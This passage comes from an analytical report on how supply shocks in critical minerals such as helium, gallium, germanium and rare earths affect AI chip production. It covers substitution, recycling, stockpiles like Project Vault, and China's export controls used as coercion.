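A better sign is how fully fabs used their machines. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports a slightly higher utilization rate in the second quarter than in the first, along with 12 percent more revenue. Its managers discussed helium in their opening remarks in April but not in July, when they talked instead about building and converting fabs fast enough to meet demand for AI chips.

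The effect on costs was about as small as the cost-share rule predicts. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin in each remaining quarter of 2026. TSMC warned in April that higher prices for chemicals and gases might hurt its profits, but its gross margin rose from 66.2 to 67.7 percent in the second quarter.

The helium shortage may still have reduced chip production somewhat. A few delayed batches at a small fab would not show up in any of these figures, and demand was so strong that chipmakers could have sold any extra chips they made. But the loss of nearly a third of world supply for more than eight months did not cause a visible fall in output. The same result is unlikely for gallium, because helium buyers could turn to American producers, while gallium buyers who lost China would be bidding for about 1 percent of the world's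 output.

### Neon in 2022

Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two week clock* compares the Qatari shutdown with the shortage of neon and helium in 2022. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, and both stopped when Russia invaded. Neon prices rose many times over, but no large chipmaker is known to have halted production for lack of it.

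Chipmakers had already seen neon prices soar in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and in the following years laser makers found ways to use less of the gas. Fabs held inventories, and South Korean companies had started producing neon at home shortly before the 2022 invasion. By that autumn, SK Hynix was getting about 40 percent of its neon from domestic sources.

These two cases are weak evidence about other materials because, in both, producers in several countries could supply the gas and chipmakers could outbid most other buyers.

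### What "at risk" means

In October 2025 China announced rules that would have extended its export controls to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology, then suspended them for a year. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the rules could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China "at risk" in the car, high-tech, defense and energy industries. Its figure for a complete halt in trade in battery-grade graphite is more than $300 billion.

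These are estimates of exposure: the value of a year's output that depends on the material. The $6.5 trillion is equal to roughly 7 percent of GDP outside China, although production and GDP are not measured in the same way. Losing all of it would mean that every exposed factory stopped for a full year, found no other supply and never caught up. To get from exposure to loss, one has to multiply by three fractions:

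lost output = exposed output × share that stops × fraction of the year it stops × share never made up

Suppose a tenth of the exposed production stopped for two months and companies later made up half of what they had missed:

$6.5 trillion × 0.10 × (2 ÷ 12) × 0.5 ≈ $54 billion

Those fractions are invented and could be worse, but with them the loss is less than 1 percent of the exposed value. The fall in GDP would be smaller still, because GDP counts only the value added at each stage, and a carmaker that stops work also stops buying steel and parts. The expected loss also depends on the probability of a cutoff.

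The helium shortage is a test of this reasoning. Chen's figures imply that the industry sold about $417 billion of chips in the second quarter and about $935 billion over the second and third quarters combined. Nearly all chip factories use helium, so an exposure estimate would have put practically the whole $935 billion at risk, but the loss was too small to see.

Exposure figures are useful for showing how many industries use a material, but much less useful for showing which shortages would be hardest to survive, because a cheap material with a good substitute can appear in many expensive products.

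Nassar and colleagues' model for the US Geological Survey comes closer to a forecast, because it accounts for other producers' responses and the probability of each cutoff. Its estimates are much smaller, but the $1.4 billion for gallium covers only one metal and one country, so it can't be compared directly with the IEA's trillions.

The model is less useful for studying AI because its scenarios cut off minerals to the United States rather than to the countries that make chips for American companies. In the model, the loss of Qatari helium might even have appeared as a small gain for the United States, because American producers could charge more for their gas. A halt at TSMC for lack of helium would have had little effect on the results, even though American companies buy most of the AI processors TSMC makes.

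## Substitution, recycling, new supply and stockpiles

A company that lost its Chinese gallium or rare earths could not switch to other suppliers the way fabs did with helium. It would have to use less of the material, substitute a different material, recover some from scrap or wait for new plants to open. A stockpile would keep it running in the meantime.

### Replacing a material and using less of it

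Substitution means replacing one material with another, while thrifting means using less of the same material in each product. Manufacturers mostly thrift, because the product keeps working the same way and needs less redesign.

Rare-earth magnets made with neodymium weaken when they get hot, so makers add dysprosium or terbium. The weakening starts at the surfaces of the magnet's crystal grains, and the added metal has most of its effect there. Makers used to mix dysprosium through the whole alloy. With a newer method, grain boundary diffusion, they coat a finished magnet with the metal and heat it so that the metal seeps in between the grains. The magnet then withstands about the same heat with perhaps half as much dysprosium.

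Many magnet makers adopted such methods after China cut its rare-earth exports in 2010 and prices soared. Motors without rare earths tend to be heavier or less efficient, so most electric carmakers have kept neodymium magnets. Thrifting can also depend on the dominant supplier, because only one company outside China sells the equipment for grain boundary diffusion.

Data center builders can replace some copper cables with aluminum, but they could save much more copper by raising the voltage. If the switch to 800 volts cuts copper use by 45 percent, as the analysis cited by Adio suggests, a site that needs 39 tons per megawatt would save about 17.5 tons per megawatt. Switching from copper data cables to optical fiber would save far less copper, and it would increase demand for germanium and laser materials, which have far fewer suppliers than copper.

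Batteries are the best example of successful substitution. GAO expects lithium iron phosphate batteries in grid storage to reduce American imports of cobalt, nickel and manganese within two to three years. But China makes over 98 percent of these batteries, so a buyer who switches to avoid Congolese cobalt may end up more dependent on China. Sodium could also replace lithium in batteries, but lithium prices fell about 86 percent between their 2022 peak and 2025, which weakened the case for investing in sodium-ion batteries.

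Substitution in one product can also free up material for another. Tolcin lists fiber optics as the largest American use of germanium and infrared optics as the second largest. Some makers of infrared lenses can switch to chalcogenide glass, which contains less germanium or none, leaving more germanium for fiber optics.

### Why chipmakers can't change materials quickly

A fab that changes an input has to show again that its chips work and will last, which engineers call requalification. Small defects add up because a fab repeats the same operations many times. Suppose a new etching gas ruins 1 percent of the chips each time the fab uses it, and the recipe calls for it 20 times. The share of chips that survive is:

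0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The fab would lose almost a fifth of its output, and its engineers might not find out for months, since a wafer typically spends about three months in an advanced fab. Chips that pass the first tests can still fail early, so manufacturers run samples at high temperature for about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to simulate years of use. Customers then do their own tests. A change that works the first time can easily take more than half a year, and a failed trial means starting again.

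Switching to a new supplier of the same material is usually easier than switching to a different material, because the fab can check the new supply's purity before using it. Helium was an easy case, since purified helium from Texas is the same as purified helium from Qatar.

A new semiconductor material takes much longer to adopt. A fab can cost more than $15 billion, and its owner chooses much of the equipment to suit particular materials. Experts told GAO that companies will not adopt a substitute until it performs at least as well as the current material. They also said that companies still focus their research on faster and smaller chips rather than more secure supplies, even after China restricted gallium and germanium exports in 2023. University researchers often can't test their ideas on production equipment. In February 2025 the United States had one public center that could make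 prototypes, and funding changes that August stalled a program to add more.

GAO's review, published in July 2026, estimated when each technology could reduce American imports.

| Technology | Materials it would save | Maturity | When it could reduce imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Cobalt, nickel, manganese | In wide use | 2–3 years |
| Battery recycling | Lithium, cobalt, nickel, copper | Mature, but the US lacks capacity | 2–3 years |
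| Recycling of chip factory scrap | Gallium, germanium, indium | One US company does it | 3 to more than 10 years |
| Recycling of chips in discarded devices | Gallium, germanium, indium, arsenic | Laboratory and pilot plants | 3–10 years |
| New semiconductors, such as boron nitride, aluminum nitride and diamond | Mainly gallium | Early research | More than 10 years |

### Recycling factory scrap

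Factory scrap is the easiest source of recycled gallium, because it is still fairly pure and the factory knows what it contains. Schnebele reports that a plant in New York reprocesses substantial quantities of scrap from makers of gallium arsenide devices. GAO found no other American company doing this in 2026.

Suppose half the gallium a factory buys ends up in its products, and a recycler recovers 80 percent of the rest. Out of 100 kilograms, 50 go into products and 40 come back as metal. The factory uses those 40 and gets 16 back, then 6.4, and so on:

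100 + 40 + 16 + 6.4 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 167 kilograms

With recycling, the factory needs only 100 kilograms of new metal where it would otherwise need 167, so it can buy 40 percent less. But each round of recycling recovers less metal than the one before, so a factory that gets no new metal will eventually run out. American industry would cut its purchases by less than 40 percent because it already recycles some of its scrap.

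The main obstacle to recycling is commercial. Recyclers need a steady flow of scrap to bring down their costs, but factories have little reason to collect it while recycling is expensive. In early 2026 the US Energy Department funded several companies to recover gallium from scrap and other sources.

Germanium recycling is further along. Tolcin reports that makers of infrared lenses routinely recycle the metal they grind away, and recyclers recover germanium from optical fiber factories' waste and from the windows and lenses of retired military equipment. There are no reliable figures for the total recovered.

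### Recovering metal from discarded equipment

A discarded server contains only a few grams, at most, of most critical minerals. The cost of collecting them depends mainly on how much metal a worker gets from each item:

cost per kilogram = handling cost per item × 1,000 ÷ (grams per item × share recovered)

A standard server contains about 0.3 grams of tantalum. If removing and sorting its capacitors costs $1 and the recycler recovers 80 percent of the metal, the tantalum costs about $4,200 a kilogram before refining, far more than new tantalum usually costs. Recovering one ton would take more than 4 million servers.

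An electric car's motor has perhaps 500 grams of rare earths in a few large magnets. Even if removing them costs $20, the same formula gives only $50 a kilogram. Both handling costs are invented, but the difference in grams is so large that better figures would not reverse the result.

Hard disk drives fall in between. Each has only a few grams of rare earths, but the magnets are always in the same place, and a data center retires thousands of similar drives at once. However, operators often shred the drives to protect their data, which mixes the magnets with steel and aluminum.

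Recyclers already buy circuit boards, mainly for the copper, gold and palladium. In the furnace, molten copper dissolves the precious metals, while tantalum and rare earths combine with oxygen and end up in the slag, a glassy waste. Some heat-based methods also fail to recover gallium, according to GAO. An A100 contains about $19 of copper at the July 2026 price, mostly in a heat sink that a worker can unscrew, so the recycler can make money without recovering any of the rarer metals.

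A 2011 UN review found that recyclers recovered less than 1 percent of the tantalum, gallium, germanium and rare earths in discarded products. The rate for gallium has hardly improved since then. Schnebele reports that the United States still recovers no gallium from discarded products.

The IEA puts the average recycling rate for key energy minerals at about 10 percent today and expects it to reach nearly 20 percent by 2040 under current policies. Copper and cobalt have established recycling industries, and old electric cars and wind turbines should supply more magnets to recycle. The average is a poor guide to recycling rates for the minor metals in chips, because it mostly covers materials used in much larger pieces.

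Growth in demand also limits recycling, since today's scrap comes from the smaller number of products sold years ago. If demand grows at a rate *g* and products last *L* years, the share of demand that recycling can meet is:

share = share collected × share recovered ÷ (1 + *g*)^*L*

Suppose demand for a metal in servers grows 12 percent a year and servers last five years. If recyclers collected half of the retired servers and recovered 80 percent of the metal in them, they would meet about 23 percent of demand. Perfect recycling would meet only 57 percent. One expert told GAO that recycled minerals could become the main American source in about ten years, with imports supplementing them. That is unlikely for fast-growing AI hardware, especially since the United States has no national program for collecting old devices and most of them go to landfills, go abroad or disappear from the records.

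Recycling could still replace a lot of new mining for the metals that data centers use in bulk. The IEA's overview of critical minerals estimates that it could reduce the need for new copper and cobalt mines by 40 percent by 2050 if governments meet their climate and energy pledges.

### Recovering by-products at existing plants

Alumina refineries can add equipment that pumps their caustic liquid through columns of resin, which binds the gallium. Workers then wash the gallium off the resin and use an electric current to deposit it as metal. Schnebele estimates that plants outside China could make 120,000 kilograms a year but made only 9,000 in 2025. Full production would be six times American use. Most of the unused capacity is in countries that no longer produce any gallium, and some of those plants stopped more than a decade ago and may need expensive repairs.

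Zinc plants can recover germanium from the residue left after they dissolve the zinc. A Canadian refinery recovers some of the germanium in zinc ore from a mine in Alaska. A mine in Tennessee that also produced ore containing germanium suspended operations in November 2023. Germanium's average price more than doubled in 2025, but the mine stayed closed, presumably because its income depends mainly on zinc.

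For this reason, the IEA argues that governments should pay more attention to copper, zinc and lead smelters. Processing fees are so low that smelters rely more on selling by-products. If a smelter closes anyway, its country loses a place to recover germanium and other minor metals and to recycle scrap.

### The cost of a new refinery

The IEA estimates that refineries outside the dominant country cost 20 percent to over 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. Suppose a refinery in the dominant country costs $100 million to build and $20 million a year to run. Repaying the investment over 15 years with a 10 percent return takes another $13 million a year, so the refinery must earn $33 million a year. A similar plant elsewhere would cost $120 million to $250 million to build and $30 million a year to run. It would have to earn $46 million to $63 million a year, so it would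 need to charge roughly 40 to 90 percent more for the same output.

A 90 percent increase in the price of rare earths would raise a magnet maker's costs by about 36 percent. The magnet maker would probably keep buying from China unless its customers or a government paid the extra cost. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) calls this extra cost a "mineral security premium" and compares it to insurance.

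Governments can support new plants in several ways. A grant helps to build the plant, while a price floor protects it afterward by paying the owner the difference whenever the market price falls below an agreed level. For a typical rare-earth refinery outside China, the *Outlook* calculates that price support would raise investors' annual return by 2.4 percentage points and cost the government about $18 million a year. A grant would raise it by 1.3 points for $3.5 million a year. The grant is much cheaper per point of return ($2.7 million compared with $7.5 million), but it doesn't protect the owner if Chinese producers cut their prices after the plant opens, which has ruined earlier entrants.

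In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, the owner of the Mountain Pass mine, a price floor of $110 a kilogram for ten years on its main product, a mix of neodymium and praseodymium. If the market price were $70, the government would owe $40 on each kilogram, or $40 million for 1,000 tons. Apple also agreed to buy $500 million of magnets from MP that month, according to TechRepublic's *G7 Critical Minerals Push Targets AI and Chip Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Such an agreement helps a new plant borrow money, because lenders can see that the plant will have a customer.

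### Which projects are producing

Many new projects have only been announced. The table below separates them from projects that are already producing, based mainly on USGS data published in February 2026.

| Project | Status |
|---|---|
| Rare-earth refining in the United States | Producing: 8,900 tons of compounds and metals in 2025 |
| Rare-earth refining in Malaysia | Producing, with output rising |
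| Tungsten mine at Boguty, Kazakhstan | Producing since 2025 |
| Germanium from Alaskan zinc ore, refined in Canada | Producing |
| Germanium from Tennessee zinc ore | Suspended since 2023 |
| Gallium and scandium from industrial waste in Louisiana | Demonstration plant, with a $29.9 million Pentagon award |
| Gallium in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea | Announced, with no primary output recorded in 2025 |

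Efforts to develop new supply have advanced most for rare earths, but mining is growing faster than refining and magnet production. The IEA expects mines outside China to have capacity for nearly 50,000 tons a year by 2035. Planned refineries could handle less than 40,000 tons, and plants for metals, alloys and magnets only about 18,000. Unless companies build more of those plants, much of the new ore will still have to go through China before it becomes a magnet.

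Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, over four times as much as in 2023, but they have paid out much less. Total investment in the sector fell 9 percent in 2025 as volatile prices and political tensions made companies more cautious. The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would take about $60 billion over ten years. The money already promised would pay for much of this if governments spent it on refineries and magnet plants, but it also has to cover many other minerals.

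### What a stockpile buys

American gallium users held about 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, and they use 19,000 a year. If imports stopped, they would run out in about 65 days. A stockpile lasts longer if users save material or find some elsewhere:

months of cover = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly savings − monthly supply from others)

A stock equal to six months of normal use would last a year if users cut their consumption by 20 percent and other suppliers provided 30 percent of normal demand. That may be enough time to qualify a new supplier, but it is not enough to build a refinery. CETEx's *Critical stocks, critical stakes* concludes that stockpiles can help with acute shocks but must be part of a broader strategy.

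The main cost of a stockpile is holding the material, since the owner can eventually sell it. The IEA's *2025 was the year when the risks of highly concentrated critical minerals* estimates what it would cost all IEA members to hold six months of their imports from the top supplier. The estimate includes interest, storage and any loss from selling old stock.

| Material | Cost of holding six months' imports |
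|---|---|
| Gallium metal | About $800,000 |
| Rare-earth magnets | Almost $90 million |
| Lithium hydroxide | Just under $300 million |

The gallium stockpile looks cheap compared with the loss it could prevent. Nassar and colleagues estimated that a Chinese cutoff would cause a $1.4 billion loss. If the stockpile halved that loss, it would save $700 million, so spending $800,000 a year on it would be worthwhile if the annual chance of a cutoff were above roughly 1 in 900. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would have a total net cost of less than $900 million a year.

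Some materials are hard to stockpile. Lithium hydroxide can be stored for only about six months, and gallium melts at around 30°C, so warehouses have to keep it cool. Magnets are made in shapes and grades for particular customers, which is why the IEA suggests that manufacturers keep their own stocks. Ore is easy to store, but a country without a refinery has little use for it.

### American and allied stockpiles in 2026

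The US National Defense Stockpile mainly serves military needs. A 2025 law gave it $2 billion to expand by 2027, according to *Trump launches $12B minerals vault to cut China reliance*. In February 2026 the government announced Project Vault, a reserve for commercial manufacturers, with a loan of up to $10 billion from the US Export-Import Bank and about $2 billion in private money.

Vault buys the materials that manufacturers commit to purchase, and manufacturers pay fees for access. According to CSIS's *Project Vault*, a company can withdraw a set amount each year if it later replaces what it took, which keeps old material from piling up. Companies can also draw on the reserve in a crisis if market conditions meet criteria agreed in advance. Participants include Google, according to The Decoder's *Project Vault*, and the hard disk drive maker Western Digital, according to Woolcott's *Demand-led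 Reserves* (2026).

The reserve is still at an early stage. In September 2026 the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria each committed $500 million. In mid-October the reserve was preparing about $1 billion in loans to manufacturers, according to *US Project Vault readies $1B loan blitz for industry* (Jamasmie, 2026). The Export-Import Bank's legal authorization was due to expire at the end of the year unless Congress renewed it.

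Vault could easily spend its money on the wrong minerals, because all 60 on the American list are eligible, including copper. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Project Vault* cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that a 60-day supply of copper would cost $4.9 billion, about 40 percent of the budget. A year's supply of gallium for American industry would cost about $11 million. Copper buyers also have many other suppliers, so gallium would be a far better purchase.

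For several minerals, Vault will have to buy from China at first, because few others sell them in usable form. Those purchases make sense for an emergency reserve but do nothing to help new producers. Defense companies worry that Vault's buying will push up prices for everyone else, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026).

In *Strengthening Project Vault*, Hendrix (2026) considers the project's voluntary membership a serious weakness. Large companies may prefer to keep their own stocks, and small ones may not realize they are at risk. Hendrix recommends compulsory membership, with fees based on company size. That would spread the cost more widely but make companies with little exposure pay for those with a lot.

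A reserve for American manufacturers would do little for the Taiwanese fabs that make most advanced AI processors. Cooperation between governments could help. Japan and South Korea already have public stockpiles, and IEA members agreed in February 2026 to work together more closely on emergency preparedness. In June, the G7 countries planned further cooperation on stockpiling and recycling.

The final table ranks materials by how quickly AI hardware makers could cope with losing a major supplier, fastest first. Some of the times come from GAO, and the others are rough estimates.

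| Material and lost supplier | Use less or replace | Recycle | New supply | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper (Chile) | 1–3 years: higher voltage, aluminum | Now: almost a fifth of supply | Weeks from other producers, at a higher price; 10 years or more for a new mine | Stores well, but expensive in bulk |
| Helium (Qatar) | Difficult for wafer cooling | About a year to add recovery equipment | Months from US producers | Weeks to months, because it boils away |
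| Cobalt in batteries (Congo) | 2–3 years: lithium iron phosphate | 2–3 years | Several years | Metal stores well |
| Tantalum in capacitors (Congo) | 1–2 years: ceramic capacitors | 3–10 years | Several years | Metal stores well |
| Gallium in power supplies (China) | 1–2 years: silicon or silicon carbide | Now for some factory scrap; 3–10 years for old devices | 2–5 years at alumina plants | Six months is very cheap |
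| Germanium in fiber (China) | No general substitute | Now for some factory scrap | 2–5 years at zinc plants | Small volumes, so fairly cheap |
| Gallium in lasers (China) | Years for partial replacement; over 10 for new materials | Now for some factory scrap; 3–10 years for old devices | 2–5 years, plus requalification | Six months of metal is very cheap |
| Rare-earth magnets (China) | 1–3 years to use less dysprosium; longer to replace magnets | 3–10 years | 5–10 years for a full supply chain | Six months costs IEA members almost $90 million |

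## Export controls as a means of coercion

A company that needs two to five years to replace Chinese gallium depends on Beijing's decisions in the meantime. Between 2023 and 2025, China restricted exports of materials including gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite, tungsten and seven rare earths. In November 2025 it suspended some of these restrictions as part of a deal in which Washington lowered tariffs and paused several of its own rules. China's control of minerals probably helped it get those terms, but it is hard to judge how much, because both governments were also withdrawing measures they had announced weeks earlier.

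### Coercion and other reasons to restrict exports

A government that uses economic coercion makes a demand, imposes or threatens a loss, and lets the target understand that complying will end or prevent the loss. Many export restrictions hurt foreign buyers but are not tied to any such demand.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo stopped cobalt exports in February 2025, after a glut had pushed the price to its lowest level in years. In October it replaced the ban with quotas, which allow 96,600 tons a year in 2026 and 2027. Congo had mined about 220,000 tons in 2024. According to the IEA, cobalt prices rose by around 130 percent, largely because of these restrictions. At 2.3 times the old price, exporters earn as much as before if they sell this share of the old volume:

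1 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 43 percent

Congo's cobalt export quota is 44 percent of its 2024 output, so the country gets roughly the same revenue and keeps more than half its cobalt to sell later. Chinese refineries, which buy most of the cobalt, have lost supply, although Congo's government did not ask any other state to change a policy.

Other governments restrict exports to protect users at home, as China and Russia did with helium in 2026, or to attract processing plants. Zimbabwe has limited exports of unprocessed lithium so that mining companies will refine it there.

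Governments also use export controls to keep sensitive goods from a rival's armed forces, regardless of how the rival behaves. The United States gives this reason for blocking sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Beijing rejects it. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that when Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called them coercion and promised to respond.

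A government's willingness to trade a control away is a better guide to the control's purpose than the official explanation, since officials can describe almost any control as a security measure. China suspended its general ban on gallium sales to the United States but kept its ban on sales of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military. The general ban therefore looks like a bargaining tool, while the military ban looks like an attempt to deny supplies to an opponent.

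### Unequal dependence and control of hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller neighbors. Both sides gain from trade, so either can threaten to stop it, but stopping is usually much harder for one of them. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for only about 1 percent of Germany's trade. Ending that trade would have forced Bulgaria to find new buyers for most of its exports but would barely have affected Germany. In Akimitsu's summary, a large state can deliberately direct its trade to small partners and later use their dependence to gain political power.

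Hirschman also stressed how hard it would be for the weaker partner to adjust to losing the trade. For minerals, this difficulty matters more than the value of the trade. American industry spends very little on Chinese gallium but has almost no other suppliers. His book also contained an early version of the concentration index that analysts now use for minerals.

Hirschman wrote mainly about pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at whole networks, such as those for international payments and internet traffic. Much of what moves through such a network passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also learn what others are doing from the traffic passing through the hub, which they call the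 panopticon effect.

A German motor maker may buy its magnets in Japan and never deal with a Chinese company, but if the dysprosium in those magnets came from a Chinese refinery, China can still interrupt the supply. Export licensing also gives the Chinese government information, because an exporter normally has to name the final user and explain what the material is for. Officials could use thousands of these applications to work out which foreign factories depend on which materials, then aim later restrictions at those factories.

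Akimitsu also cites Clayton and colleagues (2026), who modeled how a dominant state can get more by combining threats across many economic relationships. A country that could tolerate losing gallium alone might give in if it stood to lose gallium, magnets and its soybean sales at once.

### When a cutoff should work

A cutoff is most likely to succeed when there are few other suppliers, substitution is slow, little material leaks through third countries, the sender can bear the cost, and the target has no strong way to retaliate. Other suppliers, leakage and substitution all reduce the amount that the target must do without:

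unmet need = share bought from the sender − leakage − extra supply from others − savings

Suppose a country gets 90 percent of its supply of a metal from another country, which then bans all sales to it. Traders bring in 35 percent of the country's normal needs through third countries, other producers supply an extra 10 percent, and users save 15 percent. That leaves 30 percent of normal needs unmet. These figures are invented, but they show how a country that supplies nearly the whole market could still fail to cause a severe shortage.

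A country that restricts exports loses revenue, but half a billion dollars' worth of gallium is trivial for China, which exports well over $3 trillion of goods a year. Retaliation can do much more harm, because the target will withhold something that the restricting country can't easily replace. For China, that means advanced chips and the software and machines for making them.

Success also depends on what the sender asks for. A shortage that costs a country a few billion dollars might persuade it to release a prisoner but not to abandon an ally. The target must also believe that giving in will end the pressure. If it expects more demands, it may endure the shortage and invest in new suppliers instead.

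### Japan in 2010

On September 7, 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands in the East China Sea that both countries claim. Japan arrested the captain, and China demanded his release. Premier Wen Jiabao threatened unspecified action, according to the French research institute Ifri. Industry officials soon said that Chinese ports had stopped loading rare earths for Japan. Japan released the captain on September 24.

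Japan was highly exposed. China produced 97 percent of the world's rare earths, and Ifri-CIGS (2012) calculated from customs data that Japan bought 82 percent of its rare earth imports directly from China.

Analysts have argued ever since about whether there was an embargo. China denied imposing one and published no order. Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010), summarizing a *New York Times* report from mid-October, said that Hitachi, Sony and other electronics companies had received no shipments for three weeks. But Japan had trouble bringing a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) because it had no document to cite. China had also already cut its export quota for 2010 by 40 percent, to just over 30,000 tons, and exporters had used up most of it. Ifri pointed out that shipments to Japan might have fallen even without the dispute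 over a fishing boat.

The evidence for a deliberate stoppage is better. ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* cites a report in the Japanese newspaper *Asahi*, published the day the captain was released, in which an executive in China said customs officials had given instructions to halt exports until September 29. When the Japanese government surveyed companies in late September, all 31 that confirmed they traded in rare earths reported obstacles, and the government found a clear increase in problems after September 21. Exporters running out of quota would probably not all have stopped in the same week. Some kind of informal stoppage very likely took place, though it is unclear who ordered it.

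It is much less clear that the stoppage freed the captain. Japan released him about three days after it began, while manufacturers still had rare earths in stock. China was also applying other pressure, including detaining four Japanese employees of a construction company. The stoppage went on for nearly two months after the captain's release, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*. China did not repeat the stoppage when the dispute over the islands intensified again in 2012.

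The political scientist Eugene Gholz considered China's rare earth embargo the most dangerous kind of case because China controlled almost the entire supply. He still found the risk to markets and national security far lower than many feared, according to the Strauss Center's *In CFR Report, Gholz Examines Case of China, Rare Earth Elements* (2014). The market adjusted to an embargo that should have done lasting damage if any embargo on a raw material could.

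Smugglers carried rare earths out through neighboring countries, and Beijing could not police thousands of small miners. Oil refineries temporarily used other catalysts, and magnet makers changed their alloys to need less of the scarce metals. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* concludes from this that raw materials make poor political weapons. Human Progress promotes free markets, but Ifri-CIGS also describes substitution, such as some makers of high-end glass replacing the cerium oxide in their polishing powders with zirconium compounds and other materials. By 2012 Japan was importing fewer rare earths, and a smaller share of them came from China.

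Buyers still paid very high prices in 2011, before those adjustments took effect. The easiest changes were in uses such as polishing and oil refining. A glassmaker can try a new polishing powder much faster than a carmaker can replace the magnet in a motor it has already certified. China kept its quotas until it lost a WTO case in 2014 that the United States, the European Union and Japan had brought against them.

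### From licenses to a ban, 2023–2024

China's later controls were public and detailed. The United States began blocking sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. In July 2023, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licenses from the start of August. A licensing rule lets officials approve, delay or refuse each shipment without banning exports outright.

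On December 2, 2024, the United States tightened its chip controls and added 140 entities to its trade blacklist. China responded the next day with a notice that generally prohibited exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains that the notice also required stricter checks on graphite buyers and, in a separate clause, banned all dual-use exports to American military users.

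Because the general ban applied only to the United States, traders could buy the metals for delivery to other countries and then ship them to American buyers. China threatened to punish foreigners who did this but had little ability to catch them. American imports of antimony compounds from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the following months. Neither country is a major producer, so much of the antimony was probably Chinese.

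The United States did not relax its chip controls in response to the ban. China may mainly have wanted to deter new ones, and nobody can tell how many the United States would have adopted without the ban. In February 2025, after Trump's first new tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth and several other materials, including the indium phosphide used in optical transceivers.

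### The rare-earth licenses of April 2025

On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covered magnets that contain them. Because it applied to every destination, evading it through third countries such as Thailand was much harder than under the gallium ban. It also restricted supplies to European, Japanese and Korean companies whose governments had not started the dispute.

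By May, China was exporting about three-quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier. The carmakers that had to slow or stop production had only weeks' worth of magnets, and the adjustments that had helped in 2010 would have taken many months.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule exempted electronic components and products made by further processing magnets from export licensing. A manufacturer could therefore export a finished device from a Chinese factory without a license, while a competitor abroad had to wait for permission to import the magnet for the same device. This gave companies a new reason to assemble their products in China.

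The United States retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane, a gas that Chinese chemical plants import. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up its export licenses and Washington would lift those restrictions. In July, Washington also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that this was part of the agreement on magnets.

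### The rules of October 2025

The most ambitious controls came on October 9, 2025, when China's commerce ministry issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*. Under the notice, a foreign company would need Chinese permission to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another. It covered magnets containing samarium, dysprosium or terbium; parts and modules containing those magnets; and sputtering targets made with any of the seven controlled rare earths. Sputtering targets are the slabs of material that chipmakers use to coat wafers.

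A foreign-made product on the list would need a license if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. For a $200 motor, the threshold is:

$200 × 0.001 = $0.20

The Chinese notice set a licensing threshold of 0.1 percent of a product's value, so twenty cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium would be enough to bring a $200 product under the rules. The comparable American threshold is usually 25 percent, though it is lower for some goods and destinations. Many large machines would fall below the Chinese threshold, since a machine worth $200 million would need to contain $200,000 of the listed rare earths to reach it. The motors inside them could still need licenses when the machine's builder bought them, or when a fab ordered spares. The notice also covered magnets made abroad with Chinese rare earths and Chinese processing technology, with no minimum share of value.

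Every seller would have to declare to the next buyer how much of the product's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths. These declarations would extend the rule along the supply chain, beyond the reach of Chinese customs, and show China's customers, and potentially its officials, where the material went. Although China could not inspect a magnet factory in Germany, it could enforce the rule by refusing to supply a factory that broke it.

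Under the notice, officials would generally refuse exports for military use. For three purposes connected with chips and AI, they would decide case by case:

- developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers
- making the production equipment, test equipment or materials for those chips
- AI research with potential military uses

All leading AI processors are more advanced than 14 nanometers, so a supplier of magnets or targets to TSMC or its toolmakers could have needed individual approval from Beijing. "Potential military uses" could describe almost any work on a general-purpose AI model. But the AI clause would have covered only the listed rare-earth goods sought for such research, not the models or processors themselves.

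China had borrowed much of the notice from the United States. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls the technical thresholds almost identical to those in American controls, although the American threshold for flash memory is lower, at 128 layers. The notice also barred exports to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observed that this mirrored the Affiliates Rule, which Washington had issued at the end of September to extend its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

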